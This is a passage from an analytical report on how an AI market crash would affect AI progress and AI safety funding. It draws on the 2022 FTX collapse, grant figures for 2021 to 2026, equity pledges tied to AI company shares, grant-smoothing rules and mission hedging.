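| Anthropic moves half the compute that served its customers in 2025 to research | +33% | 3 months gained |
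| Google doubles the share of its chips that it gives to frontier AI research | +100% | 7 months gained |
| Interest on chip loans rises from 5.75% to 8.5% | −7% | 3 weeks lost |
| Budgets fall by half | −50% | 7 months lost |

There is a lot of compute to redirect. OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI together used only 20–30% of the world's AI compute in 2025, according to Epoch AI. Much of the rest runs other companies' products, such as advertising and recommendation systems. Google and Meta could reassign chips they own, but OpenAI and Anthropic would have to pay for a larger share.

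Moving compute from customers to research is also risky for a company short of money, because it would lose sales just when it needed them and its customers might not come back.

Higher interest rates alone would reduce chip purchases only slightly. At 8.5% interest, equal yearly payments on a five-year chip loan are about 8% higher than at 5.75%, so the same budget buys about 7% fewer chips. The greater danger is that lenders refuse to lend. In Anthropic's data centre projects, five companies borrowed $15.2 billion for sites with 1.43 gigawatts of computing capacity, and Google promised to cover part of the losses if the main tenant, Fluidstack, stopped paying rent. Epoch AI concluded in August 2026 that finance was unlikely to limit compute in the near term, at least while suppliers gave such guarantees. In a crash, suppliers would have less reason to give them, because they would be losing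 orders and their share prices would probably be falling.

Cancelled data centres would have a larger effect, but a later one, because large sites take about two years to build. A project cancelled in 2027 would reduce the compute available in 2029. The largest site known to Epoch AI in November 2026 had the computing power of 1.5 million Nvidia H100 chips, and Meta expects to have a site equivalent to 3.7 million by January 2028. If some methods work only at very large scale, losing a few of the largest sites could slow progress more than losing the same number of chips spread among many small ones.

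A company can lose staff much faster than it can lose buildings. Researchers who receive much of their pay in shares have less reason to stay when the shares fall, although in a general slump they would also have fewer places to go. Their knowledge of failed experiments is hard to replace, and AI systems can make up for losing these researchers only if the systems can already do their work.

Progress would slow much more if budgets fell instead of levelling off. Halving budgets over a year would lengthen that year's doubling time to about 7 months if software kept improving tenfold, or 12 months if it improved threefold. If budgets then stayed at the lower level, the effect would be the same as that of an ordinary halt.

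### Whether a crash would help safety

Some people who fear advanced AI would welcome a crash. Remmelt Ellen (2025), in *Preparing for an AI Market Crash*, calls a crash the best chance of restricting AI. He worries that companies earning billions from large models will become too powerful to stop. After a crash, he expects funding to become scarce, the press to turn hostile and executives to lose political influence, which would give campaigners a chance to win limits that governments could enforce. He thinks campaigners are badly prepared, and that preparing would be worthwhile even if a crash were unlikely.

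A crash might also help by giving safety researchers and governments more time. On the estimates above, a two-year halt would delay AI progress by 8 to 18 months. In that time, researchers could find better ways of testing and controlling AI systems, and governments could write rules and train inspectors. The benefit depends on whether that work continues, and a crash would probably reduce safety grants too.

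Some of the time gained could be lost when spending recovered. If researchers had found methods during the halt that needed more compute to work well, capability could rise unusually fast once the chips arrived. Data centres sold cheaply by bankrupt owners would speed up the recovery.

The political argument is plausible but has little evidence behind it. Ellen began planning for a crash in 2025, but it did not happen. Politicians began proposing limits on data centres during the boom of 2026, when AI companies were earning more than ever, so regulation does not require a crash. A crash could even make regulation harder, because a government facing unemployment and failed loans might want to help AI companies recover, and voters might stop caring about a technology that seemed to have failed.

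A crash would also leave more of the field to the richest firms. Epoch AI identifies five companies at the frontier of AI compute in late 2025: OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, Anthropic and SpaceXAI. Google and Meta make large profits from advertising and could buy chips or hire staff from struggling competitors. Gundlach and colleagues' results suggest that the biggest buyers of compute also gain the most from new algorithms, which would widen the gap. Fewer companies might be easier to regulate, but each would have more influence over regulators.

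An AI company that survived a crash with large bills and falling sales would be under pressure to release models sooner, test them less and move safety staff to products. No frontier AI company has been through a crash, so nobody knows how strong this pressure would be. A boom creates similar pressure, because companies race to release models before their competitors do, and a crash might ease that race.

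Rivals could use a halt to catch up, since copying a capability takes much less compute than reaching it first. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that warns of extinction from AI, estimates that the compute needed to match an existing model falls by a factor of 16 to 60 each year. At that rate, a model trained on $1 billion of compute could be matched a year later for $17 million to $63 million. *The Price of Progress* (2025) finds that the price of running a model with a given benchmark score falls more slowly, by a factor of 5 to 10 each year.

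Suppose a rival is a year behind the leader but can keep increasing its spending with government money. If software improves tenfold a year for both, the rival would gain almost four months on the leader in each year of the halt and catch up after a little over three years. Whether this is dangerous depends on how careful the rival is. A worldwide crash would also hurt many rivals, and they would have fewer new models to copy if the leaders slowed down.

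Even with a doubling time of 15 months, a 27-hour horizon would grow to more than 80 hours in two years. With a doubling time of 5.3 months, it would reach about 620 hours, or nearly four months of work. Complacency may still be the hardest problem to avoid, because people who took high share prices as proof that AI was powerful might decide after a crash that it never was.

The benefit of a crash also depends on when it comes. Davidson expects that fully automating AI research would make progress two to three times faster, even if the improvements did not speed up research further. With software improving tenfold a year, a halt in spending growth would slow progress by only about a third. A crash after automation might therefore leave AI improving faster than it does today.

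## How the 2022 market fall and the FTX collapse cut safety grants

A crash gives safety researchers more time only if someone still pays them. Private donors have been through one clear downturn, in 2022, when technology shares fell and the cryptocurrency exchange FTX went bankrupt. That year, one of the largest donors to AI safety lost about half its assets, and another shut down.

### Two large donors

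The larger of the two was Open Philanthropy, which renamed itself Coefficient Giving in 2025. It advises Dustin Moskovitz, who co-founded Facebook (now Meta) and the software company Asana, and his wife, Cari Tuna, on which grants to make. The couple plan to give away nearly all their wealth in their lifetimes. Berger's *Our Progress in 2022 and Plans For 2023* puts Open Philanthropy's grants at roughly $400 million in 2021. Most of its money went to causes such as global health, but about 30% of what it had given by the end of 2022 was for "longtermist" work, meant to protect humanity's long-term future from dangers such as advanced AI and pandemics.

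The FTX Future Fund opened in February 2022. Its money came mainly from FTX's founder, Sam Bankman-Fried, whose fortune Forbes estimated at $24 billion in mid-2022. The fund planned to give away at least $100 million that year, and possibly as much as $1 billion.

The fund spent quickly. It gave more than 100 outsiders budgets of $100,000 to a few million dollars to give away, and its staff usually approved their choices within 72 hours. It also invited applications from the public for three weeks, received more than 1,700 and accepted 69.

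By June the Future Fund had made 262 grants and investments worth $132 million, including $20 million for AI. By September 1 it had committed more than $210 million, according to ChainCatcher's *The FTX charity fund Future Fund has committed over $210 million* (2022). *An overview of the AI safety funding situation* (McAleese, 2023) estimates that about $32 million had gone to AI safety by August. That is 70% of what Open Philanthropy gave to AI safety in all of 2023. The true figure may be higher, because the fund counted some grants that helped people start careers in AI safety under a separate category for effective altruism, a movement that tries to do as much good as possible with a given amount of money or time.

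The grants the Future Fund was expected to make mattered even more than those it had already made. Berger (2024), in *Our Progress in 2023 and Plans for 2024*, acknowledges that Open Philanthropy had expected the fund to eventually give tens of billions of dollars to reduce catastrophic risks.

FTX's commitments made money seem plentiful, which made other donors less strict. During this period, Open Philanthropy helped buy Wytham Abbey, a venue near Oxford for conferences and workshops. After FTX failed, the grant no longer met Open Philanthropy's standard, and the funder asked the owner to sell. Berger regrets the damage to the movement's reputation, but doesn't think a grant is a mistake just because it later falls below a higher standard. He thinks that if all of a donor's grants still look good after its expected funding halves, the donor was too cautious before.

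### The fall in technology shares

Meta's shares lost almost two-thirds of their value in 2022. Open Philanthropy's available assets fell by roughly half, and the drop in Meta's shares accounted for much of that loss.

Grants still grew, but by less than planned. Open Philanthropy had aimed to roughly double its giving in 2022, which would have meant about $800 million, and to triple it by 2025. It gave just over $650 million in 2022 and dropped the 2025 target.

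Global health funding absorbed most of the shortfall. Open Philanthropy had tentatively set aside $500 million for charities recommended by GiveWell, which looks for the most cost-effective ways to help the world's poorest people, but cut this to $350 million midway through the year. *Update on our planned allocation to GiveWell's recommended charities* (2022) attributes the cut to the smaller asset base, and adds that GiveWell was on track to find at least $600 million of good opportunities, far more than the $430 million expected. The $150 million cut roughly equals the gap between Open Philanthropy's planned and actual giving, so the market fall seems to have reduced AI safety funding only slightly in 2022.

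When its assets shrank, Open Philanthropy roughly doubled the benefit it required from each dollar spent on health and similar causes. Berger explains that global health is more sensitive to such changes because many health charities are about equally cost-effective, so a small increase in the standard can exclude a lot of them. Grants to reduce catastrophic risks vary much more in cost-effectiveness. Suppose a donor raises its standard from 1 unit of benefit per dollar to 2. If its health charities all provide between 1 and 1.8 units, it will stop funding every one of them. If its AI grants provide between 1 and 20 units, most will still qualify.

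AI safety grants were also partly protected because Open Philanthropy was spending its capital slowly. *We're no longer "pausing most new longtermist funding commitments"* (Karnofsky, 2023) describes how it set a budget. If investments earn 5% a year after inflation, a donor can spend about 8% of its starting capital every year for 20 years before the money runs out, or about 5.5% for 50 years. Even after the fall, Open Philanthropy could roughly double its longtermist spending before reaching the 20-year rate. It was therefore spending about 4% of the capital available for this work, and could have lost half of that capital in a further fall without having to cut grants.

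### The end of the Future Fund

In early November 2022, doubts about FTX's finances led customers to withdraw their money, and FTX could not pay them all because it had passed billions of dollars of their deposits to Bankman-Fried's trading firm, Alameda Research. The Future Fund's staff resigned on November 10, and FTX filed for bankruptcy the next day. Fortune's *Team behind Sam Bankman-Fried charity FTX Future Fund have quit* (2022) quotes their letter, in which they warned of "many committed grants that the Future Fund will be unable to honor".

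People who had planned around a promised grant suddenly had no income for the project, and those who had already received their money might have to give it back. Under American bankruptcy law, the managers of a failed company's estate can try to recover many payments made in the 90 days before the filing. They can go back two years or more for payments that were part of a fraud, or that the company made while insolvent without getting fair value in return. Gifts are vulnerable to such claims because the giver gets nothing of value.

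A researcher who received $100,000 in September 2022 and had spent half of it by November might therefore owe $100,000 with only $50,000 left. Careful recipients stopped spending until they knew whether they would have to return the money, so the collapse delayed work that FTX had already paid for.

Some recipients agreed to return money they had received from FTX. The Alignment Research Center, an AI safety nonprofit, said it would return a $1.25 million grant because it believed the money morally belonged to FTX's customers or creditors. Effective Ventures, the charity that owned Wytham Abbey, later agreed to repay about $26.8 million, everything it had received from FTX in 2022.

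The losses also reached people who had never dealt with FTX. *Open Phil is seeking applications from grantees impacted by recent events*, addressed to people who had lost FTX funding, gives the example of a grantee who had planned to pass some of the money on to others. In December 2022, the EA Infrastructure Fund appeared to have stopped making grants and paying out those it had approved.

### A higher standard for grants

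In November 2022 Open Philanthropy paused most new longtermist commitments, including those for AI safety. It kept its existing promises and made some urgent grants.

During the pause, which lasted until about the end of December, staff ranked nearly all of the longtermist grants Open Philanthropy had made in the previous 18 months, along with some from FTX. One grant ranked above another if staff would choose it when they could make only one of the two. They then divided the list into tiers and worked out how far down the list they could afford to fund.

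About 40% of Open Philanthropy's own longtermist spending over those 18 months would have met the new standard outright. Another 30% would have qualified under certain conditions, such as taking little time to investigate. Karnofsky considered 55% a reasonable single estimate of the share that would have qualified. He still expected total longtermist funding to stay flat or rise in the following years.

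Both could be true because many more projects were now competing for the same money. Suppose Open Philanthropy had been funding $100 million of projects, and FTX another $80 million of similar quality. If all of them then applied to Open Philanthropy, a budget of $100 million would pay for 56% of the combined list. Almost half of Open Philanthropy's old grants would fail the new test even though it was spending as much as before.

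Less total funding also makes each remaining dollar more valuable. Open Philanthropy usually assumes that the benefit from a field's funding grows with the logarithm of the amount, so that each 1% increase does about the same amount of good:

**Benefit of one more dollar ∝ 1 ÷ total funding**

By this rule, if funding falls by half, the next dollar does twice as much good. Berger estimates that the loss of the Future Fund cut the money he expected philanthropists to spend on catastrophic risks by more than half. This was one reason Open Philanthropy decided to try to roughly double its spending in that area over the next few years, while keeping the higher standard.

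The increase came slowly. Grants for catastrophic risks had grown more than sevenfold between 2019 and 2022, but the number of staff working on them had only doubled. Open Philanthropy spent much of 2023 hiring, but in September it still had only one person working mainly on grants for technical AI safety research.

Smaller funds were short of money. The Long-Term Future Fund, which pays for many individual researchers, estimated in September 2023 that it would fall about $450,000 short each month for the next six months. Lightspeed Grants, a new fund with about $5 million to give, received around 600 applications. So qualified applicants could go unfunded even though Open Philanthropy had money it had not yet found a way to spend.

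### AI safety grants from 2021 to 2024

Safety grants probably peaked in 2022, fell in 2023 and partly recovered in 2024. The evidence for 2022 and 2023 comes mostly from categories broader than AI safety. Grants to build the effective altruism movement, including training for people who want to work on AI safety, rose from $109 million in 2021 to $193 million in 2022, then fell to $117 million in 2023. These figures leave out FTX, so the 39% fall in 2023 does not include the loss of grants from its Future Fund.

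In mid-2023, analysts expected the main donors to give about 30% less to AI safety that year than in 2022, although some thought this underestimated Open Philanthropy's giving. By 2024 a partial recovery was under way, but longtermist grants were still 13% lower than in 2022 after inflation, according to a reader's comparison of the figures Jacco (2025) collected in *Historical EA funding data 2025 update*.

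For 2023 and 2024, McAleese gives AI safety figures for three of the main donors.

| AI safety grants, $ million | 2023 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Open Philanthropy | 46 | 63.6 |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | 30 | 13.2 |
| Long-Term Future Fund | 4.3 | 4.0 |
| Total | 80.3 | 80.8 |

The Survival and Flourishing Fund gets most of its money from Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype. Its grants fell by more than half in 2024, which cancelled out almost all of Open Philanthropy's increase.

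McAleese's total for all sources in 2024 is $111.2 million. The other $30 million includes $10 million from the US National Science Foundation (NSF) and $9.9 million from an OpenAI grant programme. The total leaves out what AI companies spend on their own safety teams.

Annual grant totals show only roughly how much researchers had to spend each year. Donors often record a grant in the year they approve it, even if the recipient will spend it over several years. In 2021 Open Philanthropy gave $11 million over five years to the Center for Human-Compatible AI at the University of California, Berkeley. Spread evenly, that is $2.2 million a year, so the 2021 total overstates the money available in that year and the later totals understate it.

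The 2022 figures may overstate funding because some of FTX's grant money was never paid and some was returned. McAleese excluded Future Fund grants made after August 1 for this reason, but the remaining $32 million may still include grants that FTX never paid.

Analysts can also count the same dollar twice when donors fund one another. For example, Open Philanthropy supplied $5 million of the $20 million that the NSF planned to spend on AI safety research in 2023 and 2024. The November 2026 edition of Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* acknowledges the same problem in more recent figures.

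Finally, the trend depends on which donors are counted. Jacco's first version showed a steady decline in effective altruism funding after 2022. Other researchers included more donors and found that total funding rose between 2023 and 2024.

### How much of the damage came from fraud

A fall in prices alone would probably not have ended the Future Fund. An honest donor who lost three-quarters of a $24 billion fortune would still have had $6 billion. Spending 4% of that each year would have provided $240 million, more than the Future Fund had committed in total by September 2022. The donor might have made fewer new grants but could have met existing commitments, and nobody would have asked recipients to return their grants.

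This calculation is somewhat generous, because most of Bankman-Fried's wealth was in FTX and in digital tokens that would have been hard to sell during a slump. The falling market also helped expose the fraud. As cryptocurrency prices dropped in 2022, Alameda's lenders wanted their money back, and Alameda repaid them partly with FTX customers' deposits.

Fraud had also inflated the boom. If Bankman-Fried had not used FTX customers' money, he would probably have been less rich and the Future Fund smaller. Some of the funding that AI safety lost in November 2022 was therefore money it should never have had, so comparing later years with the 2022 peak overstates how much legitimate funding disappeared.

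The effects of the two shocks on Open Philanthropy are harder to separate, though the timing helps. Karnofsky attributes the higher standard to the loss of FTX's funding, the market fall and the growing number of people seeking grants. Open Philanthropy cut its global health plans while FTX still appeared solvent, but paused AI safety commitments only after FTX failed. Most of the immediate harm to AI safety therefore came from FTX's collapse. The market fall mattered mainly because it left Open Philanthropy with less money to fill the gap.

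The Future Fund never reopened, but Open Philanthropy's assets later recovered about half of their losses, and by March 2024 they were about 25% below their level at the end of 2021. Moskovitz had been gradually selling Meta shares to spread his risk, which left Open Philanthropy less exposed to rises and falls in Meta's share price.

### AI companies after ChatGPT

The downturn hardly affected AI companies. OpenAI had finished training GPT-4 by August 2022 and released ChatGPT on November 30, which was 19 days after FTX filed for bankruptcy. In January 2023 Microsoft agreed to invest a reported $10 billion in OpenAI, about 90 times McAleese's total for AI safety grants in 2024. Amazon announced in September 2023 that it would invest up to $4 billion in Anthropic.

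The surge did not reach every AI company at first. ABI Research's *AI/ML Investment Tracker* (2024) puts investment in AI start-ups at $32.9 billion in the first three quarters of 2023, 11% less than in the same period of 2022. The number of funding rounds fell by a third, so the average round grew by about a third. High interest rates made it hard for most start-ups to raise money, while investors competed to back a few leading developers.

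Spending on data centres soon grew much faster. Amazon, Microsoft, Meta and Alphabet raised their capital spending by more than 60% in 2024, while grants from the three safety donors in the table stayed at about $80 million. By then, politicians and journalists were paying far more attention to AI risk, but Berger saw little new philanthropic money for it.

The losses of 2022 are a poor model for a crash in AI shares. Safety donors lost money on social media shares and cryptocurrency while investors were becoming more enthusiastic about AI. Safety researchers therefore had less money than they had expected just as AI companies began to expand faster. A crash in AI shares might have forced the companies to slow down too.

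### FTX's Anthropic shares

FTX had also owned part of Anthropic, one of the companies that benefited most. Bankman-Fried led Anthropic's $580 million funding round, announced in April 2022, and his businesses supplied about $500 million of it. Their stake was nearly 8% of the company by early 2024.

FTX's bankruptcy estate sold the shares for $30 each in two stages in the first half of 2024, raising $884 million and then about $452 million. The total of more than $1.3 billion was about 2.7 times what FTX had paid.

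An 8% stake in Anthropic would have been worth $120 billion at the company's 2026 flotation, which valued it at about $1.5 trillion. But the estate would have owned less than 8% by then, because Anthropic had issued many new shares to investors and staff.

| Stake remaining in 2026 | Value at the flotation |
|---|---|
| 8% (no new shares) | $120 billion |
| 6% | $90 billion |
| 4% | $60 billion |
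| 2% | $30 billion |

If new shares had halved the stake, it would have been worth about 45 times what the estate received. The share prices of $30 in 2024 and $83 in 2026 understate the gain, because Anthropic had been divided into far more shares by the time it went public.

The FTX estate had good reasons to sell its stake in Anthropic. It had to repay customers and other creditors, who had already waited more than a year, and Anthropic was a private company that could have failed. Safety researchers would have had no claim on the profit anyway, because FTX's creditors came first.

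An honest donor who had made the same investment could have kept it. At $60 billion, the stake would have been worth more than 500 times all the AI safety grants McAleese counted in 2024. But the donor would have had trouble selling the shares to pay for grants until Anthropic went public, and the shares could have become worthless if Anthropic had failed.

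## Safety grants that depend on AI company shares, 2025 to 2026

Several early investors in Anthropic besides FTX were already major donors to AI safety, and in 2026 they planned much larger grants. The OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that controls OpenAI, planned to join them.

### Grants in 2025 and 2026

Manifund, a platform where donors choose projects to support, publishes the most detailed running count in its funder bulletin. The November 2026 edition lists 13 funders. Together they gave about $566 million in 2025 and expected to give about $1.85 billion in 2026.

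| Funder | Description | 2025, $ million | 2026 (expected), $ million |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | Advises Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna | 409 | 1,000 |
| OpenAI Foundation | Nonprofit that controls OpenAI | 0 | 250 |
| Longview Philanthropy | Adviser to large donors | 60 | 200 |
| Macroscopic | Swiss nonprofit | 30 | 100 |
| Astralis Foundation | Pooled fund in Britain and Sweden | No figure | 100 |
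| Survival and Flourishing Fund | Jaan Tallinn, joined by Moskovitz in 2026 | 35 | 64 |
| Lightcone Commons | New pooled fund | 0 | 45 |
| AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund | Pooled fund for urgent projects | 15 | 40 |
| Five smaller funders | | 17 | 53 |
| Total | | 566 | 1,852 |

Some money is counted twice. For example, Coefficient gave the training organisation BlueDot Impact $25.6 million over three years, and BlueDot now makes its own grants. But the five funders most likely to pass on other funders' money account for $108 million of the 2026 total, and removing all of it would lower the total by only 6%.

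The forecasts are a bigger source of error. Coefficient's $1 billion covers every catastrophic risk it works on, including pandemics, while its 2025 figure comes from its AI fund and one general fund. The OpenAI Foundation's $250 million is Manifund's estimate. In June 2026 the foundation said it was finalising more than $130 million of grants for "AI resilience", which also includes biosecurity, cybersecurity and AI's effects on young people. By November it had not published a list of them. If 70% of Coefficient's budget went to AI and the foundation gave only $130 million, the total would be about $1.43 billion, still two and a half times the 2025 total.

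Published grants are far behind these plans. By the autumn, Coefficient's database listed $287 million in 2026 grants from the two funds. It did not include $160 million for an organisation called Resolution, more than $70 million over two years for the AI safety group Redwood Research, or $10 million for a new institute led by the mathematician Jacob Tsimerman. With these, the total is about $527 million, roughly half the year's budget.

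Part of the increase from McAleese's 2024 count of $111 million is due to the two counts including different things. The increase within Manifund's own figures is more reliable, and most of it comes from donors who already supported the field. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's grants nearly doubled because Moskovitz added $29 million to Tallinn's $34 million, which was about what the fund had given the year before.

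### The AI shares behind the money

The OpenAI Foundation is the funder that depends most directly on one company. It owns 26% of OpenAI. *How AI giants will reshape global philanthropy* (Olson, 2026) values that stake at about $130 billion, which implies that the whole company is worth about $500 billion. At the $1.25 trillion valuation OpenAI was seeking in November 2026, the stake would be worth $325 billion. OpenAI's shares do not trade on an exchange, so nobody knows what price the foundation could get for a large part of its holding.

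Several older funders have links to Anthropic. When the company announced its first large funding round in 2021, it said Tallinn had led the round and named Moskovitz, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and the nonprofit now called Macroscopic as investors. Schmidt and his wife pay for Schmidt Sciences, one of the five smaller funders in the table. The OpenAI Foundation and the funders connected to these investors together account for about 77% of the grants expected in 2026.

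Not all of that 77% comes from AI shares. Early investors may have sold some of their shares, and much of Moskovitz's wealth came from Meta, although Meta's share price also depends on AI. A spokesperson said that Moskovitz and Tuna had moved their Anthropic stake to a nonprofit in 2025 to avoid profiting personally (Pollard, 2026, *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall*). They have not named the nonprofit.

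Anthropic's founders and staff own much more. The seven co-founders have pledged to give away 80% of their equity, which was worth $112 billion at the flotation price of $83 a share. That is about 1.35 billion shares, or a tenth of those outstanding.

Staff donations could also become very large because Anthropic matches them. It matches gifts of equity with Class N shares, which have the same economic rights as ordinary shares but almost no votes. Olson reports that early hires could get a three-to-one match and that about half the staff take part in donation matching. At three to one, an employee who donates $100 of shares brings the charity $400 of shares. If the price then fell 35% before the charity could sell, it would get $260, compared with $365 if the match had been in cash.

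Weinberg points out in *Anthropic's Big Charity Bill for Shareholders* that other shareholders bear the cost of the match because it dilutes their holdings. Anthropic's $2.0 billion charge for staff donations in the third quarter of 2026 was more than all 13 funders in Manifund's table together expected to give in the whole year. But employees can choose almost any cause, so most of the matched shares may go to causes other than AI safety.

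Anthropic's *Investing in the public benefit* (2026) announced another large holding, the Anthropic Public Benefit Fund. The fund will get 5% of the company's shares if stockholders approve. The board may add 2% for every 50% that the company's value rises above a set baseline. Five per cent of the 13.4 billion shares outstanding would be worth about $56 billion at the flotation price.

The extra shares make the fund unusually sensitive to Anthropic's success. If the company's value rises by half and the board adds the 2%, the fund's stake grows from 5% to 7% and its assets grow by a factor of 2.1.

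### From pledges to grants

Before promised shares can pay a researcher's salary, the owner has to transfer them to a charity or fund, someone has to sell them, and a grantmaker has to choose a recipient. Donors can also sell the shares first and donate the cash. In late 2026, AI wealth was at very different points in this process.

| Stage | Example in late 2026 |
|---|---|
| Pledged | Anthropic founders' 80%, worth $112 billion at the flotation price |
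| Transferred | OpenAI Foundation's 26% of OpenAI |
| Sellable | Up to 315 million Anthropic shares owned by staff and other insiders |
| Granted | More than $750 million in grant agreements approved by the OpenAI Foundation, for all causes |
| Paid | Nearly $200 million of the OpenAI Foundation's grants |

Lock-up agreements, which stop insiders from selling straight after a flotation, cause much of the delay. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Outlines Early Resale Dates as Selby Warns on AI Market* (2026) reports that staff and non-founder insiders could sell no more than 10% of their locked holdings on the first day. If the 315 million shares are the full 10%, this group owns about 3.15 billion shares and options. At the flotation price, these would be worth around $260 billion before subtracting the cost of exercising the options.

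MarketWatch's *The hidden catch in Anthropic's IPO* (2026) lists four later share releases between December 15, 2026 and February 2, 2027, totaling up to 1.3 billion shares. Another 1.7 billion follow shortly after Anthropic reports its annual results. Many employees cannot sell or donate most of their shares until spring 2027, according to Pollard.

Even without a lock-up, the founders could not sell all their pledged shares at once. They have pledged 1.35 billion, more than the 1.127 billion sold in the record flotation, including the underwriters' extra shares. Selling that many would probably push down the price, so the founders will need years to turn their pledge into cash.

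Some of the new holdings also have no deadline for making grants. An American private foundation must distribute at least 5% of its assets each year, but this rule does not apply to Anthropic's fund, which will be a limited liability company owned by Anthropic. Pollard and Grantham-Philips (2026), in *Ahead of massive IPOs, AI companies are sketching plans*, quote accounting professor Brian Mittendorf, who sees the announcement as "more of an intention to do things in the future" than an act. The company structure also gives Anthropic flexibility. For example, it could make payments to individuals that an ordinary charity could not.

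Many employees use donor-advised funds, charitable accounts that let people give shares now and recommend grants later. These accounts don't have to pay out a minimum amount each year, so an employee can complete a donation for tax purposes before any charity can spend it.

Forecasts of a philanthropic boom assume that donors will get through all these stages. *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs* (Stan, 2026) reports that Coefficient's chief executive, Alexander Berger, expects AI wealth to add roughly $40 billion a year to American philanthropy. Nan Ransohoff of the payments company Stripe similarly estimated at least $37 billion. Berger's figure depends on both Anthropic and OpenAI listing their shares, and OpenAI has postponed its listing until at least 2027. The historian Benjamin Soskis told Pollard that few technology executives have given away most of their wealth,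 although he thinks the urgency around AI could make this group different.

### How little is set aside for safety

None of Anthropic's large pledges reserves a portion for AI safety. According to its announcement of the Public Benefit Fund, safety research will stay inside the company because the research also has commercial value. The announcement's main example of a possible use for the fund is helping workers whose jobs AI disrupts. The fund cannot use its shares to pay for lobbying or political giving, which rules out support for some campaigns for AI regulation.

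Safety is one of several programmes at the OpenAI Foundation. The foundation's $130 million of AI resilience grants was about 13% of the $1 billion it planned to commit across all its programmes over the following year. Charities working on global health and animal welfare also expect AI staff to become donors, and Pollard describes several that are preparing for larger gifts.

Coefficient Giving is already increasing its health grants because it expects other donors to bring much more money soon. It wants to fund the best opportunities now and give charities time to grow. *$3.5 Billion in Additional Commitments to GiveWell's Recommendations for 2027–2028* (Reid, 2026) sets out total commitments of $4.5 billion from 2026 through 2028. Coefficient's *Request for Proposals* (2026) calls the rise in its global health spending a "temporary surge".

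These commitments could make safety grants more vulnerable to a crash. When technology shares fell in 2022, Coefficient cut a tentative allocation to GiveWell and largely protected its AI grants. If it treats the new commitments as firm, it will have less room to cut health spending in 2027 or 2028.

If Berger's $40 billion a year appeared, even 1% of it would give AI safety $400 million, more than two-thirds of what Manifund's listed funders gave in 2025, and 5% would give it $2 billion. Nobody has a good basis for predicting the percentage, because most of the people who will decide it have not yet been able to sell their shares.

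### How a price fall reaches grants

When Anthropic's shares recovered from about $80 in late November 2026 to about $120 in early December, the value of the founders' pledge rose from about $108 billion to $162 billion.

The table shows what the pledge would provide if the founders transferred all of it to foundations that gave away 5% a year. The last column assumes that a tenth of the grants went to AI safety.

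| Share price | Value of pledge | Yearly grants | Safety grants |
|---|---|---|---|
| 45% above the flotation price | $162 billion | $8.1 billion | $810 million |
| Flotation price | $112 billion | $5.6 billion | $560 million |
| 35% below the flotation price | $73 billion | $3.6 billion | $360 million |

At this fixed payout rate, a drop from the highest price in the table to the lowest would cut grants by 55%. But the donors' choice of causes could affect safety funding more. If safety got 2% of the grants instead of 10%, it would receive $162 million a year at the highest price, less than half of what a 10% share would provide at the lowest price.

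Foundations can soften a fall by basing their grants on the average value of their assets over several years:

**Grants = payout rate × average value over the last three years**

Suppose a foundation owns $10 billion of shares, pays out 5%, and replaces what it gives away with investment income. Suppose also that the shares lose 35% of their value and do not recover.

| Year | Value of shares | Grants at 5% of current value | Grants at 5% of three-year average |
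|---|---|---|---|
| Before the fall | $10 billion | $500 million | $500 million |
| 1 | $6.5 billion | $325 million | $442 million |
| 2 | $6.5 billion | $325 million | $383 million |
| 3 | $6.5 billion | $325 million | $325 million |

Averaging gives grantees two years to find other donors or let contracts run out, but it also means the foundation sells more shares while they are cheap. In the first year, the foundation gives away 6.8% of what it has left.

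If the shares recovered after one year, grants would fall by a total of $175 million under either method. A fixed rate on current value would put the whole cut in a single year, while the average would spread it over three years at about $58 million a year. Research groups could often absorb the smaller annual cut without laying anyone off.

Averaging works only for money that a foundation already controls. If founders and staff decide each year how much to give, they may wait for prices to recover after a crash, and their donations could fall by much more than their wealth.

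### Mission hedging

A safety donor who owns AI shares might have a good reason to keep them. In *Divest, Disregard, or Double Down?* (2017), the economist Brigitte Roth Tran argued that a charity can benefit from owning shares in the companies it opposes. If an oil boom makes climate change worse, for example, an environmental foundation that owns oil shares will have more money when its work is more urgent. Roth Tran called this mission hedging.

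Suppose an AI safety donor has $100 million and thinks fast and slow AI progress are equally likely. Each dollar spent on safety does three units of good if progress is fast, because the danger is greater, and one unit if progress is slow. The donor can hold cash or AI shares. The shares will be worth either $150 million or $50 million, so on average they are worth as much as the cash.

| Holding | Money if progress is fast | Money if progress is slow | Average good, million units |
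|---|---|---|---|
| Cash | $100 million | $100 million | 200 |
| AI shares that rise with progress | $150 million | $50 million | 250 |
| AI shares that fall despite progress | $50 million | $150 million | 150 |

If the shares rise with AI progress, they do 25% more good than cash without any increase in the expected amount of money. If they move the other way, they do 25% less. The general rule is:

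**Average good = average money × average good per dollar + covariance of the two**

The covariance is positive when the donor tends to have more money at times when a dollar does more good. In the example, it is plus or minus 50 million units.

Coefficient usually assumes that funding has diminishing returns, with each 1% increase doing about the same amount of good. Under that assumption, a donor that supplies all of the field's money loses more from a failed hedge than it gains from a successful one. If the donor holds everything in AI shares, it must be at least 76% confident that the shares will move with progress for the hedge to beat cash. If it holds a tenth of its money in AI shares, about 53% is enough.

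This is a good argument for a small hedge. Michael Dickens, who writes about investing for charitable donors, reached a similar conclusion with a preliminary model in 2022. The model allocated roughly 5–20% of a portfolio, adjusted for how much each asset's price fluctuates, to assets linked to the donor's cause. The largest AI safety donors may have far more than that in AI shares, mainly because they helped start or fund the companies.

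The semiconductor index was a poor hedge for part of 2026. If METR's trend held between the index's June record and early December, the length of tasks AI could complete nearly tripled. A donor who bought chip shares in June to fund safety work in December would have had a third less money when the work was more urgent.

The hedge worked over a longer period. On December 4 the semiconductor index was still 32% above its end-2025 level, and early investors in Anthropic had made very large gains while AI became more capable. A donor who can wait several years is therefore much better off than one who must sell shares every year to pay for grants.

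The hedge would fail most badly if AI company shares stayed low for a long time while AI kept advancing, for example after a price war between the companies. AI would become more dangerous or more widely available while the donors' shares lost value. If most safety donors owned similar shares, they also could not make up for one another's cuts.

Donors can reduce this risk by keeping enough cash or government bonds to cover several years of grants and hedging only with the rest. They can also buy shares in many companies. Anthropic shares are a worse hedge than a broad fund that also includes firms using AI, because Anthropic could lose customers to a rival even if AI improved quickly.

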